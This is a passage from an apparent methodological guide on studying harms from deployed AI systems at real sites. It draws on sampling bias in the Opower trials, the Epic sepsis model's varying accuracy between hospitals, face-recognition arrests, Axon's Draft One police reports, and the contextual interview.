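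The formula also assumes that the researcher notices the problem at every site that has it. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, simulated how many sources a qualitative researcher needs, and points out that a source may be unwilling or unable to reveal information, or the researcher may miss it. If the researcher notices the problem at only half the sites that have it, p falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Ten sites then give a 40% chance of noticing it at least once, and a 95% chance requires 59 sites.

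Software testers have long used calculations like these to plan their work. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found that a similar model fitted 11 studies well, and suggested using early results to estimate how many problems remained. Basing that estimate on an average is risky. If half of all problems each occur at 50% of sites and the other half each occur at 2%, the average is 26%. With that average, the formula predicts that five sites will reveal 78% of the problems. They would actually reveal about 53%, made up of nearly all the common problems and a tenth of the rare ones. So a researcher who stops hearing about new problems may have found only the common ones.

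### What goes wrong with volunteers

Researchers can rarely pick workplaces at random, because employers have to agree to a visit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employers have the problem, and one in ten of them agrees to a visit, compared with four in ten of the others. The problem then affects 10% of all employers but only 2.7% of the 370 who agree. Visiting 29 of those 370 gives a 55% chance of finding the problem, and a 95% chance takes 110 visits. If employers with the problem always refuse, no number of visits will find it. The bias can also run the other way, since an employer in trouble may invite a researcher in, hoping for help.

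This bias can rarely be measured, because doing so requires sound tests of the same product at many sites. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, found a case where it could be. Opower, an American company, works with electricity companies to send their customers a two-page letter. The letter compares the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, and gives tips for using less. By February 2013, the letter had been tested in 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million households and 58 electricity companies. Each trial had a control group that got no letter, so its result was reliable for its own site. The letter was also much the same everywhere, whereas most job-training schemes and most AI deployments differ from site to site.

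Allcott used detailed records on 508,295 households from the first ten sites to predict the effect at the next 101. At those later sites, the letter reduced electricity use by 1.26% on average. Two standard methods of adjusting for differences between households gave predictions that were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high, overstating the effect by between a third and a half. In a national programme, the error would have been worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year.

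The worse of the two predictions came from a sensible correction for differences between the early and later sites. More homes at the later sites had electric heating, and such homes had saved more in the early data, so the correction raised the estimate when it should have lowered it. The predictions for individual sites did not correlate with the results there.

This could happen without anyone hiding a bad result. Opower's founders talked to between 50 and 100 electricity companies to get their first ten. Companies in environmentally minded areas were keener to join, and their customers responded more to Opower's letter. Many companies started with their heaviest users, who had more to save. For-profit companies mostly waited until others had shown that the letter worked, and their customers tended to respond less.

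The early sites made the benefits of Opower's letter look larger than they were. Workplaces that volunteer for a study would probably make a harmful AI system look safer than it is, since an employer with time to host a researcher probably also has time to train its staff. Allcott describes a similar case in medicine. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After the trials went well, use of the operation nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have done better on drugs.

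A researcher who has to rely on volunteers should at least keep a list of everyone who refused. In an American study of job training, researchers approached 200 centres and 16 agreed. Readers need to know this before they trust a national figure. An employer that refuses a visit may still answer three questions by telephone about staffing, training and targets, and the researcher can use the answers to see how the volunteers differ from the rest. But knowing the differences may not be enough to remove the bias. Opower's partners differed from other large electricity companies on all 13 characteristics that Allcott compared, and correcting for known differences between households had failed to remove the bias. A developer that recruits only among its own customers, as Anthropic has done, will miss employers who tried the product and gave it up.

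### Choosing sites for contrast

Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, say that random sampling is usually unworkable when there are few cases, so researchers have to choose them deliberately. With four sites, a realistic number for a contextual inquiry, it makes sense to investigate what a problem depends on rather than estimate how common it is.

The linking mechanism suggests what should vary. With the AI summary that leaves out an allergy, the things to vary are the doctor's time to open the full record, which is largely a matter of organisational policy, and the pharmacist's check, which is a matter of support. A researcher could look for four hospitals that use the same version of the model:

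- one that gives doctors enough time and has a pharmacist on every shift;
- one that gives them enough time but has no pharmacist at night;
- one that allows only a few minutes per patient but has a pharmacist on every shift;
- one that allows only a few minutes and has no pharmacist at night.

The researcher should write down a prediction before the visits, such as that wrong prescriptions will reach patients mainly at the last hospital, and at night. A phone call and the staff rota are usually enough to tell which hospital is which. The hospitals should otherwise be as alike as possible, but this is hard to arrange. In the order-entry studies, the Pittsburgh and Seattle hospitals differed in their patients as well as their rules. It can be easier to find the contrast within one employer, between two wards or two shifts.

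With only a few sites, the findings can match the prediction perfectly by chance. Suppose a researcher compares two sites that have a rule with two that lack it, and finds the harm at exactly two of the four. If the rule made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that these were the two sites the researcher had predicted. With three sites on each side and the harm at three of the six, the chance is one in twenty. The researcher therefore also has to watch the steps between the supposed cause and the harm. If doctors at the hurried hospitals do open the full record, the explanation is wrong, even if the harm occurred at exactly the predicted sites.

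Van Rijnsoever's simulations point to another drawback. When every new source is chosen because it should add something, a researcher covers the topic in fewer steps than with random sampling, but hears the same thing from different sources less often. Repetition protects against a mistaken or dishonest informant, so if there is money for a fifth hospital, it is probably best spent on one just like the hospital where the harm appeared.

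Extreme sites are useful too, particularly to a developer. If patients are harmed even where doctors have plenty of time and good support, telling other hospitals to improve their training is unlikely to be enough, and the developer should examine the product.

| How the researcher chose the sites | What the findings can support | What they cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a full list, with few refusals | An estimate of how common the problem is, if there are enough sites | The effect of a rule that hardly varies among those sites |
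| Whichever employers agreed | That the problem can happen, and how it came about there | How common it is, or that other employers are free of it |
| For contrast in a rule or a kind of support | Whether the harm goes with that condition, as predicted | How common the harm is |
| The site with the least time and support | If the problem is absent even here, it is probably rare where conditions are easier | If it is present, that ordinary sites have it too |
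| The site with the most time and support | If the problem is present even here, better support alone will probably not cure it | If it is absent, that other sites are safe |

None of these choices lets a researcher say how much harm a system causes on average. Wilder and Zhou (2025) similarly argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that people who report a pilot of a machine-learning system should mainly claim that the system was workable, or that it met certain obstacles, and leave claims about its effect to a randomised trial or a careful analysis of trends before and after. If a system affects a whole school or hospital at once, the trial has to randomise whole schools or hospitals, which takes far more sites than a contextual inquiry can cover.

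### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented example of a figure that did not hold elsewhere comes from software for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic, an American company that sells patient-record systems to hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

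Researchers usually evaluate a sepsis prediction model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, based on data from three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

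The figures from Epic's three sites and from Michigan do not measure quite the same thing, so they do not on their own establish that the model worked at Epic's sites and failed in Michigan. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the university's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from the moment a doctor acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health agencies use, and left out scores that came after a doctor had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.76 therefore comes from the different definitions, but data from one hospital are not enough to tell how much.

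Lyons and colleagues later showed the effect of the site more clearly by testing the same model at nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 patient stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine results, which range from 0.54 to 0.72. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the model was barely better than chance. The likely reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

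Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got an average of 0.65. All eleven were below Epic's range. Another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient will get worse, averaged 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. But its results at single sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so the average would have been a poor guide for some hospitals.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient stays at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four systems. The 2021 result therefore doesn't apply to the newer version,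 though more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

Some important figures still differed widely between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. When alerts were set to catch 60% of cases, 13% of the patients flagged in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon.

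All of these researchers worked from hospital records and didn't need to watch nurses respond to alerts. The employer affects how staff respond to an alert even more than it affects the score, so rates from a contextual inquiry are likely to vary between sites at least as much as the results from records.

### What carries over to the next site

A rate measured at one site rarely holds at another, because it depends on the particular conditions of the site. A mechanism is more likely to carry over, provided that the researcher states the conditions it needs and someone checks for them at the next site. *Which Cases Do I Need?*, a review of how qualitative researchers choose and define their cases, makes a similar distinction between conceptual and empirical generalisability. An idea from one setting may be useful in another where the numbers are different.

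The newer sepsis model, for example, gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan, so Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 leaves out nearly a third of its cases. How fast a hospital can draw and test blood depends on its routines, how busy it is and its access to a laboratory.

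Neither percentage is much use to a hospital in Texas, but the hospital can check whether the same mechanism applies there. If blood counts often take more than an hour, some patients will become seriously ill before the model can give a reliable score. The hospital can time its own laboratory in an afternoon. It then needs to find out whether anything else protects those patients. A late score may do little damage if a nurse already examines every new arrival for signs of sepsis, but it could be dangerous if the hospital has dropped this check because it trusts the software.

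The link between sicker patients and poorer predictions also seems to have held with the newer version. Among the four health systems using it, the model again did best at the two where sepsis was least common, although every score was higher than those at the nine hospitals with the old version. Four systems are not many, but the pattern could easily have disappeared with a new version at mostly different hospitals.

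Researchers can understand why an effect occurs without being able to predict its size at another site. Allcott had good reason to expect larger savings in homes with electric heating, but still mispredicted the savings at later sites. A finding meant for use elsewhere should therefore state the conditions under which it held and what evidence would count against it. Instead of "Staff ignored 40% of alerts", a report could give a finding that another hospital can check, such as "Staff ignored alerts when one nurse had more than eight patients, and answered them when a second nurse was on duty".

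Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, reached much the same view after two AI projects in a large public school system. They propose a set of questions about whether an institution is ready for a particular system, including whether it has the necessary approvals, staff who can act on the results, and money for upkeep. They don't attach a standard scoring rule because only the questions carry over to other institutions.

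### When one site is enough

A deployer that only wants findings about its own organization doesn't need to worry about any of this. For example, Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, tested Epic's newer sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group trained the model on its own past patients, then ran it for almost six months in 2024, over 198,494 hospital visits, without showing the scores to doctors and nurses.

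The model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis the researchers used. With a low alert setting and the definition it was trained on, the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to check about nine patients for each real case. Whether nine is too many depends on how many nurses the group employs, not on whether the figure holds elsewhere. Nobody saw the scores, so the test could not show what staff would do with them. A contextual inquiry on a few of the group's own wards could show this, and those wards would not have to be representative of other organizations' wards.

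A deployer should be more careful about measuring the size of an effect using only its own data. Allcott also compared two ways of estimating the Opower letter's effect at a given site. One used randomised trials from other places, and the other used the site's own data without a control group. The estimates from trials elsewhere were more accurate on average, despite the bias in the early sites. If good trials exist, a deployer would do well to take the likely size of an effect from them and use its own fieldwork to find out whether local conditions are likely to change it.

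### Getting in, and protecting the people there

Access takes longer than most plans allow. In one project that Legara and colleagues describe, a team was building a model to estimate young pupils' body measurements from photographs. A first school visit gave them enough data to start, and they had an early model within two months. Getting into more schools took over six months longer, because they had to negotiate approval at each one and fit in with the school calendar. Access is even harder when the design needs contrasting sites. The one hospital with no night pharmacist may refuse, for example, so it helps to approach two or three candidates for each place in the design.

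A researcher needs the employer's permission to enter the building and may need other approvals too. In a hospital an ethics board normally has to approve the study, and a works council or union may need to agree. The vendor may also have rights under its contract with the deployer. For contractual reasons, Opower could not share household records from many of its later partners with Allcott, and Epic makes the full details of how it developed its newer sepsis model available to its customers. A researcher should therefore ask early whether the deployer may share screenshots, error rates and the vendor's documents.

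An employer or vendor can reasonably be given a fixed time to check a draft for patients' details, trade secrets and security weaknesses, but neither should be able to veto the conclusions. If employers can block a report after reading it, the published sites will be the ones whose owners liked the findings, which brings back the bias of volunteer sites. The parties should agree on this in writing before the first visit, while the researcher can still choose another site.

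An employer's permission is not consent from its staff. The ethics boards for the four-system sepsis study waived individual consent because the researchers were reusing existing records and the risk was minimal. A researcher who stands beside a nurse for two hours cannot expect the same waiver. The researcher should ask each person privately. Managers should not pick the volunteers, because they may choose their best people and staff may take the request as an order. Colleagues can see who is being followed, so a refusal is hard to keep secret. One way to reduce this problem is to observe a whole shift and let anyone ask privately to be left out of the notes.

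Patients, pupils and benefit claimants usually haven't chosen the system or the study. They should know who the observer is and be able to send the observer out of the room. The notes rarely need their names. If someone cannot decide for themselves, such as an unconscious patient or a small child, the researcher needs a relative's agreement or should stay away. Legara and colleagues describe a second project, which used recordings of pupils reading aloud to look for signs of learning difficulties. Reviewers asked that wider use wait for consent procedures, limits on who could see a child's risk score and how long the data was kept, and steps to avoid stigmatising labels. Fieldwork notes from those schools would need much the same protections.

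Workers run a different risk, because a researcher who watches closely will see people break rules. Changing names protects them only partly. Kling, for example, later named in print the consulting firm that Orlikowski had disguised. Once people know the employer, its staff can recognise "the night pharmacist" if there is only one. The researcher can keep the raw notes away from the employer, describe a practice only when several people follow it, and get a written promise that managers will not use the study to discipline anyone. These protections need an exception for immediate danger to a patient, and staff should hear about it before they agree to take part.

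These protections also affect what the study finds. Staff who expect to be punished will follow the rules carefully during a two-hour observation and return to their usual ways afterwards. If that hides a problem at half the sites that have it, the chance that ten randomly chosen sites will reveal a problem present at one site in ten falls back to 40%.

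## Comparing written policies with what people do

It makes sense to begin a contextual inquiry with documents and logs, because staff can act differently while a researcher is watching but can't easily alter last year's files. The researcher reads the employer's rules, checks the logs for signs that people follow them, and asks about any differences between the two on the first site visit.

### Turning a policy into checkable claims

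Five kinds of document are worth collecting:

- procurement papers, for what the vendor promised and which features the deployer bought;
- acceptable-use rules, for who may use the system and for what;
- escalation rules, for when someone must stop and ask, and who then decides;
- performance targets, which may leave no time to follow the other rules;
- the developer's usage terms and manuals, for the conditions the system needs and the duties that fall on the customer.

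An outsider can get many of these documents from a public body. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, campaigns against AI-written police reports. For an investigation published in July 2025, it used public records requests to collect police reports, e-mails, procurement documents, policies and software settings, and read them alongside the vendor's manuals.

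One sentence of policy often contains several claims. The City of Boulder, Colorado, tells residents that an officer reviews and approves every report its police draft with AI, and that this ensures accuracy. For that to be true, the officer has to read the whole draft, compare it with what happened, correct the mistakes and sign it, but the signature is evidence only of the last step.

The researcher then asks the same questions about each claim. Take "an officer confirms every match", a typical rule for face recognition:

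1. Who does it? If the detective who ran the search also confirms the result, nobody else has looked at it.
2. How much time do they have? A rule that takes an hour to follow will probably fail in a unit that allows ten minutes.
3. What authority do they have? The officer may be unable to drop a lead that a supervisor likes, much as a child-welfare worker may need permission to override a risk score.
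4. What record does it leave? A tick in a box shows less than a note of what the officer compared.
5. What happens to someone who doesn't do it? If no supervisor has ever sent a case back, either everyone complies or nobody checks.

Next, the researcher should decide what would count as a trace of the rule and then look for traces in past cases drawn at random. The cases fall into three groups: those whose file shows that someone followed the rule, those whose file shows that nobody did, and those whose file contains too little information to tell. The researcher should report the last group separately because it can be large.

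### Face recognition and independent evidence

Police upload a picture of an unknown suspect to face recognition software, which compares it with a collection of photographs, often mug shots, and returns the people who look most similar. Many departments let officers treat a result only as a lead and require other evidence before an arrest. St. Louis's policy, for example, described results as "nonscientific" and warned officers not to make them the sole basis for any decision.

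The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) compared police departments' rules on face recognition with their case files. The reporters identified 75 departments that used the technology, and 40 shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. At 17 of these, the records were too thin to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the other 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies.

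Of the 23 departments with usable records, 15 (65%) had made at least one arrest in which officers skipped the rule. The share among all 40 departments would be 38% if none of the 17 unclear departments had made such an arrest, and 80% if all of them had. Because a single arrest was enough to put a department among the 15, these figures don't measure how often officers skip the rule. They do show that skipping it was not confined to one or two badly run departments.

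It also matters what counts as "independent." In one of the Post's cases, a St. Louis transit detective was investigating the beating of a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform. Months after the attack, the detective uploaded a blurry still of a man whose hood and surgical mask hid part of his face. The results included Christopher Gatlin's name. Officers then showed Feldman six photographs, although he remembered almost nothing because of a brain injury from the attack. Feldman put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. After a detective encouraged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap, he chose Gatlin.

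The police could now cite a witness as well as a match. However, Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that the software may have picked someone so similar to the attacker that a witness could hardly help choosing him. To use invented percentages, suppose a witness would pick the real attacker 60% of the time and a randomly chosen innocent man 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the software has found an innocent lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Anyone checking whether police followed the policy should therefore count such a line-up as weak corroboration at best, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone records, fingerprints or an alibi that someone has tested.

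The county police told The Washington Post that they train officers to find independent evidence and that a supervisor has to review such cases, but Gatlin's case was poorly documented. The complaint against him said only that he "has been identified", without saying how, so a prosecutor could not have told from it that the case began with a computer search. The Post had reported in 2024 that police seldom disclose their use of the software. A police report mentioned a body-camera video of the line-up, but the prosecutor learned of the video only when an officer brought it up in a deposition months after the arrest. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

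A model evaluation could have found part of the problem. Federal testers had already found in 2019 that some products misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men, and seven of the eight wrongly arrested people whom the Post identified were Black. Face recognition is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that nobody had independently tested it as police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list. A developer could run that test with recruited officers and also measure how much they trust the top result. In a 2012 study from University College London, fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly match a print when the computer ranked it first.

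Even a perfect facial recognition model would not have prevented the arrest of Jason Vernau, who spent three days in jail in Miami in 2024. The software correctly identified him as the man in a bank's surveillance video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. It showed Vernau cashing a genuine $1,500 cheque on the day of a $36,000 fraud. According to his lawyer, police never checked the time stamp.

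Some of these mistakes have led to settlements. Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints pointed to someone else, and later settled with him for $300,000. Detroit paid Robert Williams the same amount and agreed to require independent evidence before officers ask for a warrant. A later list by the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, brings the number of publicly known wrongful arrests to at least 14, though some of the increase may come from better reporting.

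Individual officers may now also face consequences. The Post had found four uncorroborated arrests in Florence, Kentucky, where the local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense. In November 2026 a federal judge let a wrongful-arrest suit against a Florence detective go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from personal liability. Police had arrested and jailed the plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. His complaint says that department policy allowed officers to use a match only as a lead. A researcher who asked the fifth question in Florence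 two years earlier would have got a different answer.

### AI-drafted police reports

Draft One, made by the American company Axon, writes police reports from body-camera audio. It transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, without using the video. The officer edits the draft, types their name under a statement that it is accurate, and submits it or pastes it into the department's records system. Hundreds of American departments use the tool, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026).

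Prosecutors rely on these reports when they decide on charges, and *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) points out that an omission or addition can make a weak case look strong or a strong one look weak. Fradella and White describe an Australian test on a past case in which the draft said a man with a hidden gun had threatened a woman's life, although she had said on the recording that there were no threats.

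A developer can look for such errors before release by running the tool on old recordings. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a similar test of three kinds of AI by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In one assault case, according to the input, nobody had taken the victim to hospital, but the AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. Error rates varied between products and between types of report. The researchers also asked experienced officers to correct reports containing planted mistakes, and they missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI text, so officers on duty might do better.

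Without the original draft, it is hard to check whether officers correct AI-written reports before signing them. EFF found in 2025 that Axon's Draft One deleted the original as soon as the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. An Axon product manager had said at a public discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another Axon manager argued that officers are not required to keep every draft they write in a word processor.

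The comparison between Draft One and a word processor isn't convincing. An officer writes every word of a report typed in a word processor, while a Draft One report mixes the officer's words with AI-generated text, and a court may need to know which is which. In Las Cruces, New Mexico, an independent auditor told the city council about a 2025 report that someone had challenged as partly inaccurate, and the officer could not remember which sections the AI had written, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Police audit includes warning about AI-generated reports*.

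California has since required departments to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. Under Penal Code section 13663, they must also name the AI program in the report and record who used it and on which footage. The law partly addresses Axon's concern about disclosure by providing that a draft does not count as an officer's statement.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a change to the product, a feature announced for December 2025 that keeps the original draft. The feature is available only in the United States and is off by default, to give departments time to update their policies. Manuals like this one belong in a policy check because they can show in detail what each safeguard records.

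| Claim in a department's policy | Trace to look for | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reviewed the draft | The officer's typed name under the statement | Whether the officer read it. An officer can also copy up to half of the text in short pieces before having to sign |
| An officer corrected the mistakes | Differences between the first draft and the final report | Whether unchanged sentences were accurate or nobody checked them |
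| Officers change at least 20% of the words | Axon's optional block on reports with too few changes | Whether the changes mattered, since moving words around counts |
| Officers do not use the tool for domestic disputes | A blocked request, then a second one with a different incident type | Whether the officer was dodging the rule or fixing a slip |
| The draft contains only what is on the recording | The first draft beside the transcript | Whether an extra detail came from the AI or from the officer's spoken or typed notes, which Draft One does not store |

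According to the guide, when a department creates a new user role in Axon's system, people in that role can by default read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot watch the video. Until an administrator gives them access to the video, the department is asking them to confirm a draft they can check only against their memory and a machine-generated transcript.

Axon also offers a safeguard that plants absurd errors in the draft, such as a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Removing them shows that someone at least skimmed the text. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that it shows much more, because real AI errors look nothing like the planted ones. Boulder's police have tried a monthly audit that compares finished reports with the video, which takes more work but tests accuracy directly.

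Departments also count on supervisors to catch mistakes. The ACLU, which opposes these tools, describes a study in which 92 senior officers, who averaged 22 years of approving reports, read 80 reports without knowing that Draft One had helped write 20 of them. They did no better than chance at identifying those 20. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. But accuracy was one of five ratings, and five independent ratings would produce at least one result this strong (p = 0.038) by chance about 18% of the time, so this is only moderate evidence that the reports were worse. The officers' failure to identify the AI-assisted reports matters more for a policy check, because a supervisor told to read such reports with extra care needs them to be labeled.

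Labels also make AI-drafted documents easier to find. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a label on AI-drafted reports. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for those reports, staff searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such requirement and replied that they could not produce a list.

### Usage targets and bans

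By 2026, many employers were pressing their staff to use AI, and others had forbidden it. Either policy can make the checks an employer relies on ineffective.

Pressure to use a tool often starts with a promise that it will save time. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Axon and a competitor, Truleo, have claimed that AI cuts the time officers spend on reports by 80% to 90%. Independent studies do not support this claim. According to the ACLU, Ian Adams and colleagues found in 2024 that Axon's Draft One saved no time, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) found that a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. The police chief in Las Cruces nevertheless calls Draft One "a meaningful time-saver", and results may well differ between departments.

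Suppose a police chief turns the vendor's promised 80% cut in report-writing time into a target. Fradella and White cite a study of 85 officers in which a report took nearly an hour, so the target would leave about 12 minutes to generate, check and correct the draft. If the recording lasts half an hour, watching all of it at normal speed would put an officer over the target. The handbook would still include the rule that officers review each draft in detail, but following it would count against them.

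A target for how much officers use the software causes a different problem from a target for speed. Axon's software can give a manager a report on each officer's use of Draft One, but the quality of an officer's review is much harder to measure. A manager who has to justify the purchase is therefore likely to rely on the usage figures. Axon's guide tells officers to discard a bad draft and write the report themselves when editing would take longer. If the department counts only signed drafts, discarding one makes an officer look reluctant to use the software. A researcher can check whether the target discourages officers from discarding drafts by using the logs to compare the share of requests that never led to a signature before and after the target began. A sharp fall, with no new version of the software, would suggest that officers had started to keep drafts they would previously have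 discarded.

By contrast, a ban can leave nothing to check. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any police narrative written with AI. In one otherwise excellent report, the AI had named an officer who was not at the scene, and the office reasonably feared that officers would certify false reports and lose their credibility in court. But if senior officers cannot recognise an AI-assisted report by reading it, prosecutors probably can't either.

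The Federation of American Scientists reports that some officers already use free public AI tools. An officer who pastes notes into one leaves no entry in Axon's logs, bypasses its safeguards and may give a victim's details to a company that trains its models on them. California's law might not cover this, because it describes systems that work from recordings or an officer's dictation rather than typed notes.

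Hidden use under a ban may have other causes. Officers may turn to free tools because their department has bought nothing, or because they like a tool they know from home. To test whether the ban is the cause, a researcher needs the same before-and-after comparison as for any other harm, ideally with a similar department that had no ban. The data can come from records of visits to chatbot sites on work computers, though these miss personal phones, or from private interviews, provided that the promise not to discipline anyone is already in writing. A survey can cover more people, but staff may not admit to breaking a rule in a questionnaire from their employer, and a company that sells approved AI tools benefits from a high figure for unapproved ones. The researcher should find out who paid for a survey before using its numbers, and prefer one by researchers with nothing to sell.

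A ban can still be the right policy. It gives prosecutors grounds to reject a report when they discover AI use, and it keeps honest officers away from a tool that makes serious mistakes. But the department shouldn't take an empty log as proof that everyone complies.

### Failures of management

A developer could reply that these are failures of management, because no one at a software company can make a detective check an alibi, and no test before release will show which detectives won't. Some commentators read the Post's findings similarly. Fortune (2025) blamed institutions rather than the companies that build the tools, and the trade publication Biometric Update made the same point in its headline, *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*.

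The reply is right about Vernau's arrest and about who should discipline the detective, but it is less persuasive about Gatlin's arrest. The user manual for the St. Louis system stated that an image had to be of high quality, yet the software accepted a blurry picture of half a face and returned several names. The system's makers could have had it reject such pictures or warn that the result was close to worthless. How the software handles poor pictures is a material property, and they could have tested it without meeting any detectives.

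Developers can also learn more about their customers' habits than the reply suggests. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their own AI-drafted reports, Axon, which was tracking the tool's use internally, exported the list for them. Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with the reports officers submit and summarises the changes. The programme is meant to improve Axon's drafts, and agencies can withdraw from it. The same comparison would show which departments submit nearly all their drafts unchanged, but not whether officers looked at the recording first.

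A developer can plan for customers breaking a rule without predicting which ones will. Once 15 of 23 departments have made arrests without corroborating the software's results, skipping this check is an ordinary way to use the product, whatever the developer intended, so it makes sense to measure how often the software is wrong when nobody checks. Similarly, Axon turns Draft One off by default for felonies and for any incident that ends in an arrest, but lets departments turn it on. If many do, Axon should test the tool on felonies as thoroughly as on traffic stops.

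## Watching and interviewing people at work with the system

A log can show that an officer signed a report nine minutes after the draft appeared, but not what the officer looked at in that time. To learn that, a researcher usually has to sit beside someone doing the job and ask about it while they work.

### The contextual interview

Beyer and Holtzblatt's contextual interview has four principles: context, partnership, interpretation and focus. Context means the researcher goes to the person's workplace, watches them handle their own cases rather than sample tasks, and looks at whatever they use along the way, such as a workaround written on a sticky note. Partnership means the two alternate between working and talking about the work. Interpretation means the researcher says aloud what seems to be going on, so the person can correct it on the spot. Focus means the researcher steers the conversation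 towards the subject of the study. In a study of harm, the linking mechanism provides the focus because it specifies the steps where someone might or might not catch a mistake.

The researcher starts the two-hour session by promising the worker confidentiality, asking permission to record, getting an outline of the job and agreeing which tasks to watch. The researcher then spends most of the session watching the worker and asking questions. At the end, the researcher sums up what they think they have learned, and the worker has a last chance to correct it.

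People tend to answer general questions with the official version of their job, often without noticing. The researcher therefore asks about a particular occasion, preferably a recent one, and has the person retell it in order with the file open. This also covers events too rare to see in two hours of observation, such as the last time the system got something badly wrong.

In an invented example, a hospital doctor uses an AI model that summarises patients' records. The researcher asks how she uses the summaries, and she replies, "I always check it." The researcher asks her to open the file of the last patient she saw and show what she did. She says she read the summary and compared its doses with the medication list, because the summary's doses are sometimes wrong. She didn't open the allergy page, because a red banner appears if there is an allergy. "So you check the doses, and the banner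 takes care of allergies?" the researcher asks. "Mostly," she says, and explains that if a patient comes from another hospital, the banner stays blank until a nurse fills it in. The researcher asks where this patient came from, and she looks and finds that it was another hospital.

The doctor does check every summary, as she said. But a developer who heard only her first answer would assume that doctors catch missing allergies, when this doctor catches wrong doses and relies for allergies on a banner that is sometimes blank. That useful detail came out when she corrected the researcher's guess. Some people will agree with any interpretation out of politeness, so it helps to offer one that is specific enough to be wrong.

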